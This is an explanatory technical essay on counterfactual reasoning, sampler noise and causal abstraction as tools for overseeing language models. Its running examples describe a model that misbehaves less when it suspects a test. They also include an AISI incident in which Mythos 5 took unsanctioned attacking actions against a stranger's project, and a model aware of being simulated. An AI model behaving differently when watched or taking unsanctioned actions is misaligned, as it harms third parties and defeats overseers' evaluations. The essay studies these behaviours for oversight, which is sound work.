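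The other kind of failure occurs at step 4. If the logs don't contain K, K is a hidden common cause of T and Y, and all three are in one fragment. T is 1 on one wire of that fragment, because we observed it, and 0 on another, because we set it. Lorenz and Tull consider this failure less fundamental, since recording the common cause would fix it. Some noise will always be unobserved, so they think it unrealistic to expect anyone to learn the functions themselves.

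In this case, the overseer can still find the answer. Shpitser and Pearl mention an algebraic trick that works for any cause with only two values. The 40% for all runs is the average of the rates for runs with and without suspicion, since each group makes up half of the total. In runs without suspicion, setting T to 0 changes nothing, so their rate is the 28% in the logs. The rate for the others must then be (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.28)/0.5 = 52%, as before. The overseer needs an experiment that sets T to 0, but doesn't need to set K. The procedure misses this solution because it doesn't account for how many values a variable has.

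### What Lorenz and Tull prove

Lorenz and Tull prove that id-cf is sound, meaning that any answer it returns is correct. The proof is short because each step only replaces a diagram with an equal one.

A procedure is complete if it fails only when there is no single answer. Proving this requires constructing two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on the counterfactual, and whether that is possible depends on which boxes the category contains. Lorenz and Tull don't construct such models. They argue that id-cf is complete for ordinary finite probabilities because it translates a criterion that Shpitser and Pearl had already proved complete, and they leave their own proof to future work. Given the trick for two-valued causes, a completeness result has to be about queries in general, without assuming how many values each variable has.

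*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) later proved completeness for a version of Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm that works from whatever experiments are available. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes software that an overseer can use to run the original algorithms.

Lorenz and Tull know of no proof that Richardson and colleagues' result, which lets us treat hidden variables as having no causes, extends to counterfactuals. The conventional theory has this gap too.

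Lorenz and Tull also suggest a broader definition of a counterfactual that would suit many oversight queries. The worlds could differ by soft interventions, such as one that reduces the model's suspicion without removing it. The evidence could also be uncertain, like a probe's reading of T. Each counterfactual would then have two versions, because Pearl's and Jeffrey's updates treat uncertain evidence differently. They don't say which version is more natural, and they don't yet have a procedure for identifying either.

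### Small miracles and backtracking

If the laws of nature are deterministic, T could have been 0 only if the laws or the background conditions had been different. David Lewis held that the laws would have been different. In the closest world where the model suspects nothing, the past is as it was until a "small miracle" prevents the suspicion. Lorenz and Tull see the do-intervention in their definition as a formal counterpart of this miracle, without implying that anyone could carry it out. An important difference is that Lewis needed a way to judge which worlds are closest, whereas an SCM already specifies which mechanism to replace and what stays the same. Pearl describes such interventions as "principled minisurgeries" that take the place of Lewis's miracles.

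The other option is to keep the laws and change the background conditions, which philosophers call backtracking. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) compares the two options on the model X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the noise terms U_X, U_Y and U_Z must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| Method | X | Z |
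|---|---|---|
| Set Y to 3 and keep all the noise | 1 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Backtrack by raising U_Y to 2 | 1 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Backtrack by raising U_X to 2 | 2 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 |
| Backtrack by raising both to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5 |

Backtracking gives a single answer only if we also specify which changes to the noise count as small. Backtracking falls outside Lorenz and Tull's definition, in which all worlds share exactly the same noise, but other frameworks allow it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that models based on Lewis's closest worlds can include backtracking unless they match a causal model so strictly that the background conditions must stay fixed. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) keeps the parallel worlds but uses a joint probability distribution to describe what they share, so two worlds can be anything from independent to fully synchronised.

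Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people switch between the two readings depending on context, and they regard each as suited to different tasks. Backtracking is useful for diagnosis, which is much of what an overseer does. Suppose the monitor flagged a run in which the model misbehaved, and the overseer asks whether the model would still have misbehaved if there had been no flag. Under Lorenz and Tull's definition it certainly would, since the monitor's box comes after the misbehaviour and replacing it changes nothing earlier. Someone backtracking might answer that it probably wouldn't, because the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and a missing flag usually means the model behaved well.

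## Why probabilities alone do not settle a counterfactual about a language model

id-cf could not answer the overseer's question about a clean run because the noise behind misbehaviour affects both worlds, and no experiment shows how the two worlds share it. The answer still has limits. In the test example, the chance that the model would have misbehaved without its suspicion lies between 45% and 60%. We can find these limits by writing out the possible effects of the noise.

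### Three ways to share the noise

Take the artificial-looking scenarios, in which the model misbehaves 15% of the time if it suspects a test and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Let the noise be a number u, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At least three functions produce these two rates:

| Noise | With suspicion, the model misbehaves if | Without suspicion, the model misbehaves if |
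|---|---|---|
| Monotone | u is below 0.15 | u is below 0.60 |
| Independent | u is below 0.15 | a second number, drawn separately, is below 0.60 |
| Opposed | u is below 0.15 | u is above 0.40 |

The noise determines what the model would do in both worlds, so every run belongs to one of four types. The three functions differ in how common each type is:

| Type of run | Monotone | Independent | Opposed |
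|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves either way | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Misbehaves only without suspicion | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Misbehaves only with suspicion | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Behaves well either way | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

In each column, the probabilities of the types that misbehave with suspicion add up to 0.15, and those of the types that misbehave without it add up to 0.60. An experimenter can set T to 1 or to 0 in a given run, but not to both, and so can learn only these two sums.

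In the run in question, the model suspected a test and behaved well, so the run is either one that misbehaves only without suspicion or one that behaves well either way. If the scenario looked artificial, the chance that the run is of the first kind is 0.45/0.85 = 0.529 with monotone noise, 0.600 with independent noise and 0.706 with opposed noise. If it looked natural, the chances are 0.158, 0.200 and 0.211, in the same order. Given what happened, the scenario looked artificial with probability 0.34/0.435 = 0.782. Averaging the two cases with this weight gives 0.448, 0.513 or 0.598 as the answer to the overseer's question, depending on the noise.

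No other noise can give an answer outside this range. Among artificial-looking runs, 60% go wrong without suspicion, and at most 15% could go wrong both with and without it. So between 45% and 60% go wrong only without suspicion. Monotone noise gives the lower limit and opposed noise gives the upper one. They also reach the corresponding limits for natural-looking scenarios.

An experimenter who set T to 0 in new runs would measure 40%, which is below the whole range. An overseer who gave 40% as the answer for this run would therefore be wrong whatever the noise is like. The figure is too low for the same reason it was too low for suspicious runs in general.

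The width of the range depends on what happened in the run. If the model had misbehaved despite suspecting a test, the range would be 0 to 1, because without the suspicion it would certainly have misbehaved under monotone noise and certainly not under opposed noise. The range is narrower for the clean run because a model that suspects a test usually behaves well, so we learn little about the noise when it does. If suspicion always made the model behave well, we would learn nothing about the noise from a clean run, and the answer would be 52% under every noise model.

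### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem is clearest when suspicion has no measurable effect. Suppose the model misbehaves in half of all runs whether or not it suspects a test, and let the noise be a fair coin. One possible function makes the model misbehave on heads in either case, while another makes it misbehave on heads if it is suspicious and on tails if it isn't. Experiments can't distinguish the two. But given a clean run under suspicion, the first function implies that the model would certainly have behaved well without suspicion, and the second implies that it would certainly have misbehaved. If some runs follow the first function and the rest follow the second, the probability that it would have misbehaved can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on the mix.

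Every channel in FinStoch splits into a function and noise, a property Fritz calls randomness pushback. The coin example shows how much two splits of the same channel can differ.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every SCM, the results of all possible experiments leave some counterfactual undetermined. "Almost every" means that an SCM whose parameters are picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception. The overseer can still calculate some counterfactuals from the graph and data, such as the 52% for all suspicious runs. The theorem also leaves open whether extra assumptions about the functions could settle the rest.

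### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid raised a more basic objection in 2000. A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody sees both responses, and no data can show how the two are correlated. Dawid considered it metaphysical to draw conclusions that depend on this correlation. He argued that someone choosing a treatment needs only the distribution of outcomes under each option. On this view, the three noise models for the test example are one scientific theory written in three ways, and no fact could make 0.448 right and 0.598 wrong.

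Dawid's argument seems right for release decisions, because all three noise models give the same forecast, but it is less satisfying for someone who has to judge a single run.

One reply is to report the range. Its limits depend only on quantities that the overseer can estimate, so the claim that the answer is at least 44.8% is as testable as those estimates. Jin Tian and Pearl derived general limits of this kind in 2000, and Dawid later worked on similar ones for the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. In the test example, the overseer can find the range without recording K, because an experiment that sets T to 0 is enough to work out the 52% for suspicious runs. Since 13% of those runs went wrong anyway, the limits are (0.52 − 0.13)/0.87 = 0.448 and 0.52/0.87 = 0.598, the same as before.

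The other reply is to assume something about the noise. Pearl showed that if a cause can only push a yes-or-no outcome in one direction, the counterfactual has a single answer. Here that answer would be 0.448, assuming that suspicion never makes the model misbehave in a run where it would otherwise have behaved well. An experiment can refute this assumption by finding a kind of scenario in which suspicion raises the misbehaviour rate, but no experiment can confirm it.

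Under monotone noise, no run misbehaves only when the model is suspicious. There is some reason to doubt this for real models. Mythos 5 often stated during its attacks that nobody real was at risk, and a model that thinks this may do things it would otherwise avoid.

### How a language model picks its words

Dawid was writing about patients, whose noise nobody can inspect, but part of a language model's noise comes from a computer program. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and anyone who has the weights knows this function. A small program called the sampler then uses random numbers to pick a token.

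A simple sampler lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number lands. Another method, the Gumbel-max trick, draws a separate random number for every token and picks the token with the highest score:

score of token t = log(probability of t) + U_t

Each U_t equals −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently for each U_t. U_t then has a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

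Suppose there are two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the noise is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The scores are −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so A wins. If a slightly different prompt had made the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the scores with the same noise would be −0.06 and −0.70, and A would win again. Whatever the noise, if A wins with the original probabilities, it also wins with the new ones. If B had won with the original probabilities, it would lose to A with the new ones in a quarter of cases.

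This is an example of counterfactual stability, a property that Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019. Another token can replace the original only if the change multiplies the new token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. With two tokens, stability is the same as monotone noise. With more tokens, stability rules out some replacements but doesn't determine how often the others occur. For example, suppose the sampler picked B when the probabilities were 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The following table shows how likely it is to pick B again, with the same noise, after the probabilities change.

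| New probabilities of A, B, C | Line in the order A, B, C | Line in the order B, A, C | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.60, 0.25 | 7/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |

In the first row, B's probability grows by the largest factor, so a stable sampler must keep B. When the line is in alphabetical order, C sometimes replaces B anyway because the segments have shifted. In the second row, C's probability doubles while B's stays the same. Stability allows C to replace B here but doesn't determine how often, and all three samplers satisfy it in this row. They also produce text with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell them apart by reading their output.

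Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give a further argument for Gumbel-max in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. The argument assumes that each token has a fixed strength, which is the network's raw score for it, that the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each score, and that it picks the token with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model like this in 1927 for how people choose between options. With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise then reproduces the network's probabilities. This makes the counterfactual unique, but only if we accept Thurstone's model. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the choice as an appeal to precedent and note that other samplers also satisfy stability.

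### Rewriting a text with the same noise

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that uses Gumbel-max and stores the state of its random number generator at every token. To find out what the model would have written if one word had been different, the researchers change that word and regenerate the rest with the stored noise.

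Asked for a story about a captain, the open-weight model Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, touches its gold and is left with nothing. The name was then changed to Maeve. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the same noise, it matched the original for several sentences, up to the discovery of the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and he did. The name should not have affected the plot, but it slightly changed the probabilities of later tokens, and once one token differed, every later probability could change too.

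The story also shows that stability doesn't carry over from tokens to whole texts. Each token stays the same unless another token becomes more likely relative to it, but a sad ending can still become a happy one. Overseers mostly ask about whole runs, so they can't infer from a stable sampler that more suspicion always shifts a run's misbehaviour in the same direction.

Chatzi and colleagues repeated the test on answers to 2,000 questions from real conversations, using Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct. They changed one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. On average, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the same noise than when they drew fresh noise. This held even when they restricted the sampler to the most likely tokens, a common practice that removes the guarantee of stability.

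In another experiment, the models invented people for a census, and the researchers asked what each person's income would have been had the model given them the other sex. The men and women that Llama invented had the same median income. Yet changing a man into a woman usually left the person's income the same or lowered it, and changing a woman into a man usually left it the same or raised it. Comparing only the two medians would not have revealed this effect. The size of the effect for any one person still depends on the choice of sampler.

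Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody stored. They work out which noise could have produced it, which is Pearl's abduction step carried out token by token:

1. Draw the winning token's score from the distribution of the highest score.
2. Draw every other token's score from its own distribution, cut off at the winning score.
3. Subtract the network's contribution from each score. What remains is a possible value of the noise.

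They then feed this noise into a modified model. Running the procedure many times gives a distribution of counterfactual texts.

They wanted to find out whether common ways of editing a model have side effects. They gave the original models the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens for each edit, and asked how the edited model would have continued the same openings. One edit to GPT2-XL, an older model, changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. It should have left nearly all of these sentences unchanged, but the counterfactual sentences differed from the originals by about 10–15% in edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other. This was the most precise method they tested. Training Llama 3 to follow instructions, for example, changed a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter into one about a squash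 player.

They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% moved it to Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The Rome figure probably understates how often the edited model names Rome in new text, because the noise was inferred from sentences where the original model had picked "Paris" and so favours "Paris".

### When the same word means something else

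*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this pull towards the original token. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The agent picks 2. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The noise inferred from its first choice favours the token "2", so a token-level counterfactual makes the cautious agent more likely to confront the lion.

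Pona and colleagues therefore describe each action by a more abstract variable, such as whether it is courageous. They infer the noise behind this variable and use it to predict whether the agent would have been courageous in the jungle. Then they choose among the actions that fit the prediction. The method needs only samples from the model, though many of them, so an overseer can use it without access to the weights.

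They tested it on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, after changing the model's activations to make its biographies of men resemble those of women. The most likely profession in the counterfactual biography differed from the original in 40% of cases with the token-level method and 4% with the abstract method. In a second test, they changed the last token of a prompt and compared the emotion expressed in the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token-level method and 2% with the abstract method. For a small Llama model, it changed in 37% and 5%. When another language model chose the categories, the gap was smaller, with changes in 67% and 41% of cases for the Llama model.

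The bear and lion example is a convincing objection to treating "2" as the same choice in both places. The test results are weaker evidence, because the method conditions on the profession and the researchers then measure whether the profession stays the same. If the change to GPT2-XL's activations does make the model turn surgeons into nurses, an overseer looking for side effects would want to know, but a method that keeps the profession fixed would hide it.

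Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, give the ordinary results of intervening. The same is true of the token-level method. Both methods therefore match every experiment but can still give different answers about a single run, as the noise models for the test example can. The token-level method's advantage is that it can describe the program that actually produced the text, which the abstract method overrides by design. The abstract method suits an overseer who wants to treat the agent as a decision-maker with traits such as caution and can defend the choice of traits.

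### What a logged seed settles

For a change that affects only the network's probabilities, the answer becomes more definite as the overseer learns more about the sampler:

| What the overseer knows | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| The probabilities only | A range |
| The probabilities and the sampling method | One probability |
| The probabilities, the method and the random numbers used | One definite text |

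Chatzi and colleagues are in the last position because they stored the random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues are in the middle one, provided the software used Gumbel-max. If it picked tokens another way, their counterfactuals describe a different sampler with the same probabilities.

Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state at each token, which takes little memory. They point out that saving only the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough. A regenerated text begins from a longer input that already includes the first part of the answer, so the generator would restart from its first number instead of continuing from where that part ended.

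Even a complete record of the sampler's random numbers doesn't settle every counterfactual. Suppose an overseer adds a sentence to a model's reasoning and regenerates what follows. The 200th token of the new text may belong to a different thought from the 200th token of the old one, so giving both the same random number is only a convention. Matching the random numbers sentence by sentence, or restarting them at each action, could give a different answer. The record also omits other sources of randomness, such as replies from websites and other people, or small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers.

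The answer may also be definite but of little interest. With a line sampler, whether an agent would have attacked could depend on how the developer numbered the tokens. The answer would still be true of the program, but an overseer who wants to know how strongly the model was inclined to attack would learn more from the probabilities.

### The replays of the AISI incident

Investigators want a counterfactual for cases like the run in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at the challenge by several models, and in 21% of the attempts by Mythos 5 alone. If investigators had restarted the challenge with one thing changed and seen no unsanctioned action, they would have learned little about the run that went wrong, because most restarts have no unsanctioned action even when nothing is changed.

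*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) summarises how alignment failures contributed to the incident. The replays in the accompanying technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues start much later in the run, just before the model submitted its malicious code. They begin with an edited summary of the model's earlier work, and a simulator generated the results of its actions using information from the original transcripts.

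Each replay drew fresh randomness, so the attack rates are interventional, not counterfactual. To answer the counterfactual question, the researchers would have had to restore the sampler's state from the original run, reuse the original results wherever the model took the same actions, and generate a single continuation.

In this case, however, the two questions have nearly the same answer. Let p be the probability of an attack from that point without edits, and q the probability with them. Since the original run did attack, the chance that it would also have attacked with the edits lies between

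(p + q − 1)/p, or 0 if that is negative, and q/p, or 1 if that is smaller.

With all 16 edits, the model attacked in every sample, so q and both limits are close to 1. However the noise works, the original run would almost certainly still have ended in an attack with those edits. When the DO NOT ATTACK section is added as well, q is 3/25, or 12%. Adding the 16 edits had not changed the attack rate, so p must also be close to 1. Both limits are then close to 12%, because if the model attacks for nearly every value of the noise, observing an attack gives almost no information about the noise. If p had been only 50%, the limits would have been 0 and 24%.

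The small number of samples matters more here than the choice of noise model. With three attacks in 25 samples, a standard 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 3% to 31%. The simulator can also introduce error, because a model may detect the simulation and act differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results.

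The choice of noise model matters much more for questions about the start of the run. Suppose AISI wanted to know whether stating the rules more clearly at the start would have prevented the unsanctioned actions in this run, and found that doing so lowers their frequency from 21% to 10% of runs (the second figure is invented). The chance that this run would still have included unsanctioned actions could then be anywhere from 0 to 48%. To narrow that range, AISI would need the sampler's states from the original run. Even with those, the clearer statement would soon lead the model to write different text, and the answer would depend on how AISI matched the original noise to the new tokens.

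## Relating a neural network to a causal model people can read

In the test example, T records whether the model classifies its situation as a test. No part of a neural network is labeled T, and each layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, so an overseer who wants to set T to 0 must decide which activations to change and what values to give them. Causal abstraction tests this choice. It treats the network as a detailed causal model, relates it to a small one whose variables people can read, and requires interventions on the two to have matching effects.

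### Swapping part of a computation

Consider two small networks that add three digits. Each has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs h₁ + h₂.

| Network | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first | x₁ + x₂ | x₃ |
| Right-first | x₁ | x₂ + x₃ |

Suppose we think that a network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. As a causal model, this hypothesis has the mechanisms S = X₁ + X₂ and O = S + X₃, where O is the output. Both networks always give the right total, so we can't tell from their outputs which one fits the hypothesis.

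We can test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention, in which we run a network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 3, 2) and the source (6, 2, 4). Under the hypothesis, S is 8 for the source, so running the base with the source's S should give 8 + 2 = 10.

| Run | Hypothesis | Left-first | Right-first |
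|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Source | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Base, with S or h₁ from the source | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The right-first network fails, and swapping h₂ instead of h₁ doesn't help, because the output is then 7. In general, h₁ stands for S only if

N(x, h₁ ← h₁(x′)) = A(x, S ← S(x′))

for every base x and source x′. The left side is the output of the network N on x with h₁ taken from x′, and the right side is the output of the hypothesis A under the matching intervention. For the left-first network, both sides equal x₁′ + x₂′ + x₃. For the right-first network, the left side is x₁′ + x₂ + x₃, which is correct only when the two inputs have the same second digit.

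An overseer can test a candidate for T in the same way. The base is an artificial-looking scenario that the model takes for a test, and the source is a natural-looking one that it doesn't take for a test. The overseer replaces the activations that supposedly hold T in the base with those from the source. According to the table of channels, the probability of misbehaviour should rise from 0.15 to 0.60, the value for an artificial-looking scenario that the model doesn't take for a test. If it stays at 0.15, the activations don't hold T, or the rest of the network doesn't use them. If it rises only to 0.20, the value for natural-looking scenarios, the swap has probably changed K as well.

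### Why these queries have exact answers

The earlier difficulties came from things the overseer couldn't observe, such as hidden common causes and the functions behind a channel. Inside a network with known weights, every activation is a known function of earlier ones. Once the input is fixed, nothing is random until the sampler picks a token. The network is therefore a structural causal model (SCM) in which the overseer knows every function and has a record of the input.

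To find out what the network would have computed with h₁ = 8, we set h₁ to 8 and run the remaining layers. This answers both the interventional question and the counterfactual question about that particular run, because there is no unknown noise to infer. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, contrast this with the study of weather or human brains, where the detailed causal model is unknown.

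Each swap can be checked exactly, but the consistency equation must hold for every pair of inputs. Three digits give a thousand inputs and a million pairs, and a computer can check them all. A language model has far too many inputs for that, so researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

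### When a variable is spread over several neurons

The left-first network keeps S in a single neuron, but trained networks often spread a concept over many. A third network, the mixed network, has h₁ = 3S + x₃, h₂ = 2S + x₃ and output 2h₂ − h₁. It also adds three digits correctly. On the same base and source as before, we need an output of 10, but swapping h₁ gives −8, swapping h₂ gives 26, and swapping both gives 12.

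The activations still encode S, because h₁ − h₂ = S and 3h₂ − 2h₁ = x₃. These two formulas are an alignment map, a reversible function from the neurons' activations to coordinates that stand for the high-level variables. For the base, S = 4 and x₃ = 2. We replace the base's S with the source's value, 8, and convert back, which gives h₁ = 26 and h₂ = 18. The output is then 36 − 26 = 10.

Nobody knows the right formulas for a real network in advance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that trains the alignment map. The method starts from an arbitrary map, performs many swaps, and adjusts the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match those of the hypothesis. The network's weights stay fixed.

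### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Interchange interventions are one kind of query that a low-level model and a high-level model might share. Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper covers many kinds with one equation:

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

Here ∘ means "after", Q_L is a query to the low-level model, Q_H is the matching query to the high-level model, and τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. Running the low-level query and then translating the output must give the same result as translating the input and then running the high-level query. τ must be deterministic, and every high-level value must be the translation of at least one low-level value.

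In category theory, a family of maps that can slide past every process in this way is called a natural transformation. A model's queries form a category, and a functor assigns each query its answer, much as a functor assigns channels to the boxes of a causal graph. An abstraction is then a natural transformation between the two models' functors.

Lorenz and Tull illustrate this with an example from earlier work on abstraction. Two advertisements may influence 99 people who vote on a petition. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes. The translation τ counts the yes votes in each group. The translation works because the result depends only on the total. If one person's vote counted double, two patterns of votes with the same group totals could lead to different results, and the equation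 would fail.

Abstractions come in two kinds, depending on which model's queries we start from. In a downward abstraction, each high-level query has one low-level counterpart. For example, opening the wire for group 1 corresponds to opening the wires for its 33 voters, with no values chosen yet. An upward abstraction starts from specific low-level interventions, and many of these can correspond to the same high-level one. There are about 573 million ways to make exactly 20 of the 33 voters vote yes, and all of them count as setting group 1 to 20. Most earlier definitions were upward. Lorenz and Tull consider the downward kind more basic, because plugging values into its open wires usually produces the upward version.

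The main forms of causal abstraction differ in the queries that must match and in how the low-level variables represent the high-level ones:

| Form | What must match | Where each high-level variable is |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen list of interventions | Anywhere |
| Interchange | Interventions with values that some input produces | In its own set of low-level variables |
| Constructive | Do-interventions with any value | In its own set |
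| Counterfactual | Joint outcomes in parallel worlds | In its own set |
| Distributed | As for interchange or constructive, after a change of coordinates | Spread across shared variables |

Interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction. Suppose the left-first network adds correctly when h₁ is at most 18, the largest sum of two digits, and outputs zero when h₁ is higher. Every interchange intervention still succeeds, because no source input gives h₁ a value above 18. But setting h₁ to 25 always gives zero, whereas no value of S would. The difference matters when researchers steer a model by shifting its activations in some direction, since this may create states that no input produces. This is one possible reason the fourth model that Heidari and colleagues steered gave erratic results.

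Counterfactual abstraction follows work by Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim. The low-level and high-level models must both be structural causal models (SCMs), and they must agree on what happens in several worlds that share the same noise. Suppose the low-level model is a language model together with its sampler, and the high-level model is the overseer's model of suspicion and misbehaviour. Then at most one of the monotone, independent and opposed noise models can be a counterfactual abstraction of the language model and its sampler. If one is, the overseer no longer has to assume how the noise works.

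For distributed abstraction, we first rewrite the network in new coordinates, as we did with the mixed network, and then apply one of the other definitions to the rewritten model. The resulting interventions are generally not do-interventions on the original neurons. For example, setting S to 8 in the mixed network sets h₁ to 24 + x₃, which still depends on the third digit.

### Matching one mechanism at a time

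All these forms compare what the models do as a whole under some intervention. Lorenz and Tull add a stricter one, mechanism-level abstraction, in which every mechanism of the high-level model must correspond to a specific part of the low-level diagram. In the left-first network, the mechanism S = X₁ + X₂ corresponds to the neuron h₁, and O = S + X₃ corresponds to h₂ and the output neuron together.

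They prove that a constructive abstraction has this property exactly when the low-level wiring meets a certain condition. For deterministic models, such as neural networks, the condition is that the low-level variables that stand for one high-level variable may influence those that stand for another only through the ones that stand for its direct causes. For instance, the first digit may reach the output only through the neurons that stand for S. An overseer can check this from the wiring diagram alone, without performing any interventions. The voting example meets the condition. A trained network may not meet it easily, because each neuron typically feeds every neuron in the next layer, which gives the first digit many paths to the output that bypass the neurons for S.

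Random mechanisms need a stronger condition. Suppose a low-level variable Z affects both X and Y, but the high-level model omits Z and has separate mechanisms for X and Y. If we replace each of these mechanisms with its low-level piece, the box for Z appears twice. As with the coin flips, the duplication matters only if the box is random, in which case the pieces don't fit together into the original diagram.

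Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had already defined abstraction in nearly the same way. They map the diagrams of the high-level graph into those of the low-level graph and require a natural transformation whose components are deterministic. Checking this requires only one comparison of the models for each high-level mechanism. They claim that their definition is equivalent to the usual one, in which the models agree on all interventions.

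Lorenz and Tull find a gap in this argument. Englberger and Dhami assume that for any two sets of variables, only one diagram from the first to the second uses no box more than once. But if a graph has an arrow from K to T, more than one diagram from K to T meets this condition. One accepts a value of K and runs the box for T on it. Another discards that value, draws a new one from the box for K, and runs the box for T on the new value. Only the first shows the effect of setting K.

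The definition can be repaired by allowing only diagrams built directly from the causal graph, with no boxes whose outputs are all discarded. This makes it the definition of mechanism-level abstraction, so the claimed equivalence fails. In one counterexample, a single constant Z feeds both X and Y in the low-level model, while X and Y each have their own constant in the high-level model. Both models give the same results under every intervention on X and Y, but the box for Z would have to appear twice.

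### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for readable variables. This is a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. The list is longer because a network may store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

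Superposition makes it hard to intervene on concepts separately. Suppose two neurons store three concepts as directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Activating all three equally gives the same activations as activating none, because the directions sum to zero. We can tell the concepts apart only if few of them are active at once.

Englberger and Dhami express this in terms of functors. In an ordinary causal model, the joint values of several variables are all combinations of their separate values. With superposition, there is still a map from combinations of concepts to activations, but different combinations can map to the same activations. The functor is then called lax. In their account, training a sparse autoencoder means looking for an abstraction from this lax model to an ordinary one, in which each concept has its own wire.

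An overseer can learn from the description what a successful autoencoder would have to achieve, but not whether a particular one has succeeded. Lorenz and Tull's distributed abstraction doesn't cover this case directly, because its change of coordinates must be reversible. Two neurons have too few states to represent three independent concepts if each concept takes as many values as a neuron.

### An alignment map that does the work itself

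The mixed network needed an alignment map to reveal S. With a flexible enough map, we can also find S in a network that never computes it. Take an all-at-once network in which h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the output is h₁. Its other neuron holds the three digits written as one number, h₂ = 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, but has no effect on the output. Now define the new coordinates

u₁ = h₁ − (the last digit of h₂), u₂ = h₂.

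On every input, u₁ equals x₁ + x₂, as the left-first hypothesis requires. For the base (1, 3, 2), the neurons hold 6 and 132, so the coordinates are 4 and 132. We replace the 4 with the source's 8, then convert back by adding the last digit of 132. This gives h₁ = 10, which is the correct output. The method works for every pair of inputs.

If we subtract the first digit of h₂ instead of the last, u₁ becomes x₂ + x₃, and the network also passes every test of the right-first hypothesis, even though it adds all three digits in one step. The sum of 8 and 2 appears only because the alignment map adds the last digit when it converts back.

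Sutter and colleagues prove that this is possible very generally. For any neural network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes that:

1. the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is;
2. different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
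3. in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
4. the network has enough layers and neurons to follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
5. the network solves the task.

The all-at-once network meets all five conditions. The general proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because different inputs produce different activations, the map can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables from the activations and assign it its own coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the information that later steps need. A swap can then create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can send such a combination to any activations that produce the desired output, and the third assumption guarantees that these activations exist.

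Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second assumption if it computes with perfect precision. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their possible outputs in practice.

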